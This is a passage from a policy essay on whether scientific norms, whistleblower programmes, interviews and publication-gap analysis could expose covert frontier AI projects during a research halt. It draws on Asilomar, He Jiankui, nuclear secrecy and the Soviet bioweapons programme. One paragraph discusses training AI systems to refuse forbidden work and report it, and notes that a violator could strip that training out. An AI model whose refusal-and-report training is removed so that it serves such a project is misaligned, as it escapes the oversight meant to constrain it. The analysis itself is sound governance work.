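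Most of this comes from people who later succeeded and may overstate how few believed in them. Still, it suggests that one rich patron and a few dozen sympathetic researchers can be enough to overcome a whole profession's disapproval. A covert project would find this harder because it could not, as DeepMind could, state its goal publicly and wait for interested people to get in touch.

The same reviewers and hiring committees enforce norms against unfashionable ideas and norms against dangerous ones, but we should judge the two kinds of norm differently. If an idea is merely unfashionable, the profession loses little by letting a few people try it, and their success or failure will show who was right. But if the idea is dangerous, success may be the harm that the norm exists to prevent. Building a capable general AI was a good answer to people who had said it was impossible, but it doesn't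 show that such an AI is safe.

### Asilomar and the gene-edited twins

Biologists have tried to restrain dangerous work by agreement, with very different results. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared creating a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they had assessed the risks.

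About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk, and not to carry out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Berg later maintained that scientists everywhere had observed the original pause.

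Several things made this pause easier to keep than a halt on AI would be. Few laboratories had the technique, and the people asking for restraint included its inventors, who had the most to gain from using it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, supplied other laboratories with the small ring of DNA that carried the new genes, and asked them to promise not to use it for certain hazardous experiments. The full pause lasted only seven months, so a scientist who broke it would have risked her reputation for a small lead.

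In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. An international summit had declared three years earlier that such births would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also prohibited them. The condemnation was immediate. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

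He Jiankui was punished severely for breaking the norm, but it hadn't stopped him. He seems to have misjudged it, since he had hired a publicist and expected at least some scientists to praise him. The case is more troubling for the idea that norms expose forbidden work, because several scientists in the United States had known of his plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford told him months beforehand that the idea was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy in the spring of 2018, replied that he disapproved, and remained an adviser to one of He's companies. Neither they nor the other scientists who knew alerted the authorities or the public.

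Stanford investigated its staff and found no misconduct. They had told He Jiankui their objections, as the norm seemed to require, and it wasn't clear whom else they should tell. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a channel for reporting illegal or unsafe gene editing. A scientist may sincerely disapprove of a project and still not report it, particularly if the person running it is a former student or has spoken in confidence.

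AI research under a halt would resemble gene editing in 2018 more than DNA research in 1974, because many people have the basic skills, a small experiment is cheap, and the halt might last for decades. The norm on embryo editing has weakened within a few years, as the companies described earlier show.

### Two guesses about deterrence

In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a ban on publishing better AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. They would leave the remaining 0.1 percent to the police and intelligence agencies.

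Scher is less optimistic. He estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its former level, because violators might go to prison, the work would probably acquire a strong stigma, and investors would withdraw. He says the figure depends heavily on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban.

Nobody has measured either number. Yudkowsky and Soares give no data for theirs, and Scher calls his informal. The two estimates also describe different things. Yudkowsky and Soares's 99.9% would mean little if it referred to the whole population, because most people would never publish an AI algorithm anyway. If it refers to researchers, and there are 20,000 of them, about 20 would carry on. Scher's range would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 working full time. Twenty scattered researchers might achieve very little, but 2,000 could staff a large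 project if they found one another.

Both guesses combine the effects of law and norms, so neither estimates the effect of disapproval alone. The history of biology is only a rough guide. Scientists apparently complied almost completely with Berg's letter without any law, but it asked only for a short delay. In the stem cell comparison described earlier, countries with legal or cultural constraints had less than half the share of the restricted research that they had in similar fields. That is a substantial fall, though much smaller than either guess. However, many of those countries banned only some of the work, and most of the penalties were probably milder than those Scher has in mind.

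### The people who would carry on

The number of people who continue matters less if they are unusually careless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described part of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, even if only one of them takes it. Each honestly but imperfectly estimates the action's net benefit, and acts if the estimate is positive. The decision then depends on the most optimistic person, who is also likely to be the most mistaken.

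If an action is harmful, and each of N people independently has a probability q of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 1%, that probability is 1% for one person, 63% for a hundred people, and over 99% for five hundred.

A norm against building superintelligence most easily deters researchers who already have doubts about it. If 100 out of 10,000 researchers were convinced that building it quickly would be good for the world, a norm could shrink the field by 99% and leave all 100 at work. The norm would still be useful because those 100 would lose the help of 9,900 colleagues, but they would also lose the people most likely to tell them to stop.

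Nuclear physicists faced a version of this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible and asked physicists outside Germany to withhold their results on uranium. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting that each splitting atom released several neutrons, which is what a chain reaction needs. This wasn't reckless by the standards of the time, since good scientists published quickly. But Szilard's American colleagues then saw little point in holding back their own results, so one group's decision effectively settled the matter for everyone.

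Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, for example by acting only if a majority would agree. This might persuade a cautious researcher who hadn't noticed that others had considered the same step and declined. It is less useful for somebody who doesn't share the group's aims. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions people in the AI industry who openly say that humanity should give way to machines, and they presumably wouldn't defer to a majority that wants to survive. Deferring also does harm when the majority is wrong. If Hinton had deferred on every unpopular idea, he would have given up neural networks.

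### Finding a project through its people

A single member who disagrees with a secret project may also be enough to expose it to investigators. The project's difficulties would start with recruitment. Scher puts the pool of relevant experts in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is small enough for authorities to know who many of them are and therefore to notice some of the approaches made to them.

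Suppose a secret project needs 100 researchers and one in ten of those it approaches accepts. It must approach 1,000, and 900 will refuse. If each refuser has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, we should expect nine reports. Sting operations would make recruiting harder still, because a researcher who received a secret offer couldn't tell whether it came from a real project or from the police. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation doesn't apply to a state that orders an existing team into secret work. But it suggests that the norm is a greater threat to a project that must recruit strangers than to one that already has its staff.

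Once a secret project is running, the main risk of exposure comes from its own members. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of people credited on three well-known models, which offers an idea of how many people might disclose such a project. The table adds a hypothetical team of 30 and shows the chance of at least one disclosure within a year, assuming each person independently has the same small chance of making one.

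| Team | People | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small team | 30 | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 25% | 94% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 41% | More than 99% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 71% | More than 99.9% |

The credits leave out many people who might notice something, such as those who build and maintain the data centre, but they also include people who contributed little. The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because people who work together influence one another and, as Baker and colleagues point out, a project can choose loyal people and watch them.

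The Soviet biological weapons programme leaked far less than such a model predicts. It employed tens of thousands of people, so if each had a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, there should have been dozens of disclosures a year. Yet Western governments got no detailed inside account until 1989, about fifteen years after the programme's major expansion, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more could hardly leave the country or contact the press. A covert AI project in a similar state might stay secret just as long.

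Governments could make disclosure easier. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to inspectors, so that they can recognise a false statement. Regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors would make it harder for an employer to keep them apart. Scher models financial rewards on an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties the government collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. In a secret state project there might be no penalty to share, so other governments would have to pay the reward themselves.

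A clear instruction from leaders can also change what employees feel free to reveal. Scher cites James Schlesinger, who as director of the CIA in 1973 ordered all staff to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. Their replies filled nearly 700 pages. Scher thinks world leaders could similarly declare that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. This would give a reluctant engineer some official support for refusing, if she believed her leaders meant it.

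Inspectors could also question researchers who haven't come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another, especially about details they didn't expect to discuss. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, though this could frighten someone who wants to accuse that government. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists would not speak to them without a witness or a tape recorder. Iraq turned out to have no active programme for them to hide, so their reluctance was not a reliable sign of guilt.

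Specialists disagree about how reliable whistleblower programmes and interviews are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge both likely to be effective, and Scher now ranks whistleblowers and intelligence work as probably the best ways to find covert projects. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple, cheap and available at short notice, but call their reliability unclear. Nobody reported He Jiankui, which supports the more cautious view.

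### When researchers fall silent

Outsiders may notice a secret project because its members disappear from public life. In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov visited a university library to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British specialists on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to say so.

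American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back such papers, after failing to agree the year before. Their restraint kept results from Germany, but an attentive reader could infer from it that the subject had become important. Flerov's letter may have helped persuade the Soviet government to resume nuclear research later in 1942, but it was at most one of several reasons, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941.

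Investigators could look for similar gaps in AI research. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific papers as part of its checks on nuclear programmes. But researchers stop publishing for many ordinary reasons, such as taking a job at a company that keeps its methods secret. Suppose 5% of 20,000 AI researchers stop publishing in a normal year, and a covert project hires 50 others. Investigators would then have 1,050 names, of whom about one in twenty had joined the project. They could shorten the list by checking who had a known employer, or by looking for several former colleagues who stopped publishing at the same time.

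A halt would make silence even less informative, because it would stop nearly everyone from publishing frontier research. Flerov could draw his conclusion from silence because he knew the names of a small group of physicists and expected them to publish.

### The cost to privacy and lawful research

Most of the people under suspicion would be innocent. Scher counts a researcher as high-risk if she has the relevant skills and resources or if her permitted work resembles the forbidden kind. That would include many AI safety researchers. The measures he lists for high-risk researchers include monitoring software on their work computers, advance registration of research plans, and secured offices without personal phones. Some safety researchers might change fields instead, and the halt would then lose people it needs, since its purpose is to give safety research time to succeed.

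Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels are much less intrusive than constant monitoring, though a large reward might encourage someone to denounce a rival. Scher includes research into better lie detectors among his options, because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this research, because a government could use a reliable lie detector against dissidents as easily as against secret AI projects.

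Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by asking employees only about a narrow, agreed list of subjects and checking only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. This would exempt nearly all academic research. It would also miss a small group looking for a better algorithm on a few machines. Norms have the best chance of affecting this kind of project, because such a group needs colleagues more than equipment.

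All these methods depend on a project needing people. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a hidden project would need fewer researchers and have fewer who might regret joining. Norms have no obvious way to deter an AI system, which has no career to lose. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who maintain the data centre. They also suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove this training, but the person who did so might talk. Scher sees one advantage in the shift to AI researchers, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

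### Where AI norms stand in 2026

At present the profession rewards the work that a halt would forbid. Leading companies pay their researchers very well, and a paper that improves a frontier model brings prestige. A discussion group on general AI that Legg started at Google DeepMind had around 600 members by 2023, about a quarter of the staff. The old stigma around general AI has gone, and the people who build the models have not yet developed a new one based on danger.

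Many researchers are nonetheless worried. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

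Signing a statement requires little sacrifice, however. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no leading company did. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. According to Scher and colleagues, he explained that others would build superintelligence even without him. Berg and his colleagues were in a stronger position in 1974 because they had agreed to postpone the same experiments they were asking others to postpone.

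An open letter of July 2026 had a milder title, "Pacing the Frontier". A norm about pace is acceptable to more people than a norm against the work itself, but it is harder to enforce. Colleagues can recognise someone who edits an embryo, but they would struggle to say which engineer at a large company is working too fast, and an engineer accused of it could reasonably reply that her employer sets the schedule.

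AI researchers have occasionally enforced a norm against an institution. In 2018 more than 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. They called it off within days, after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers had a clear demand, and KAIST depended on foreign collaborators, whereas a secret state laboratory would have none to lose.

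Excluding an institution can also make a shared norm harder to build. In May 2019 the IEEE, an engineering society based in New York, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals. It was trying to comply with American trade restrictions, but many Chinese researchers saw the ban as political. Chinese scientists protested, some resigned from its editorial boards, and the society lifted the ban within days. A halt led by the United States and China would need researchers in both countries to disapprove of the same conduct and to hear about it when it happens. Both are less likely if they no longer review one another's papers or attend the same conferences.
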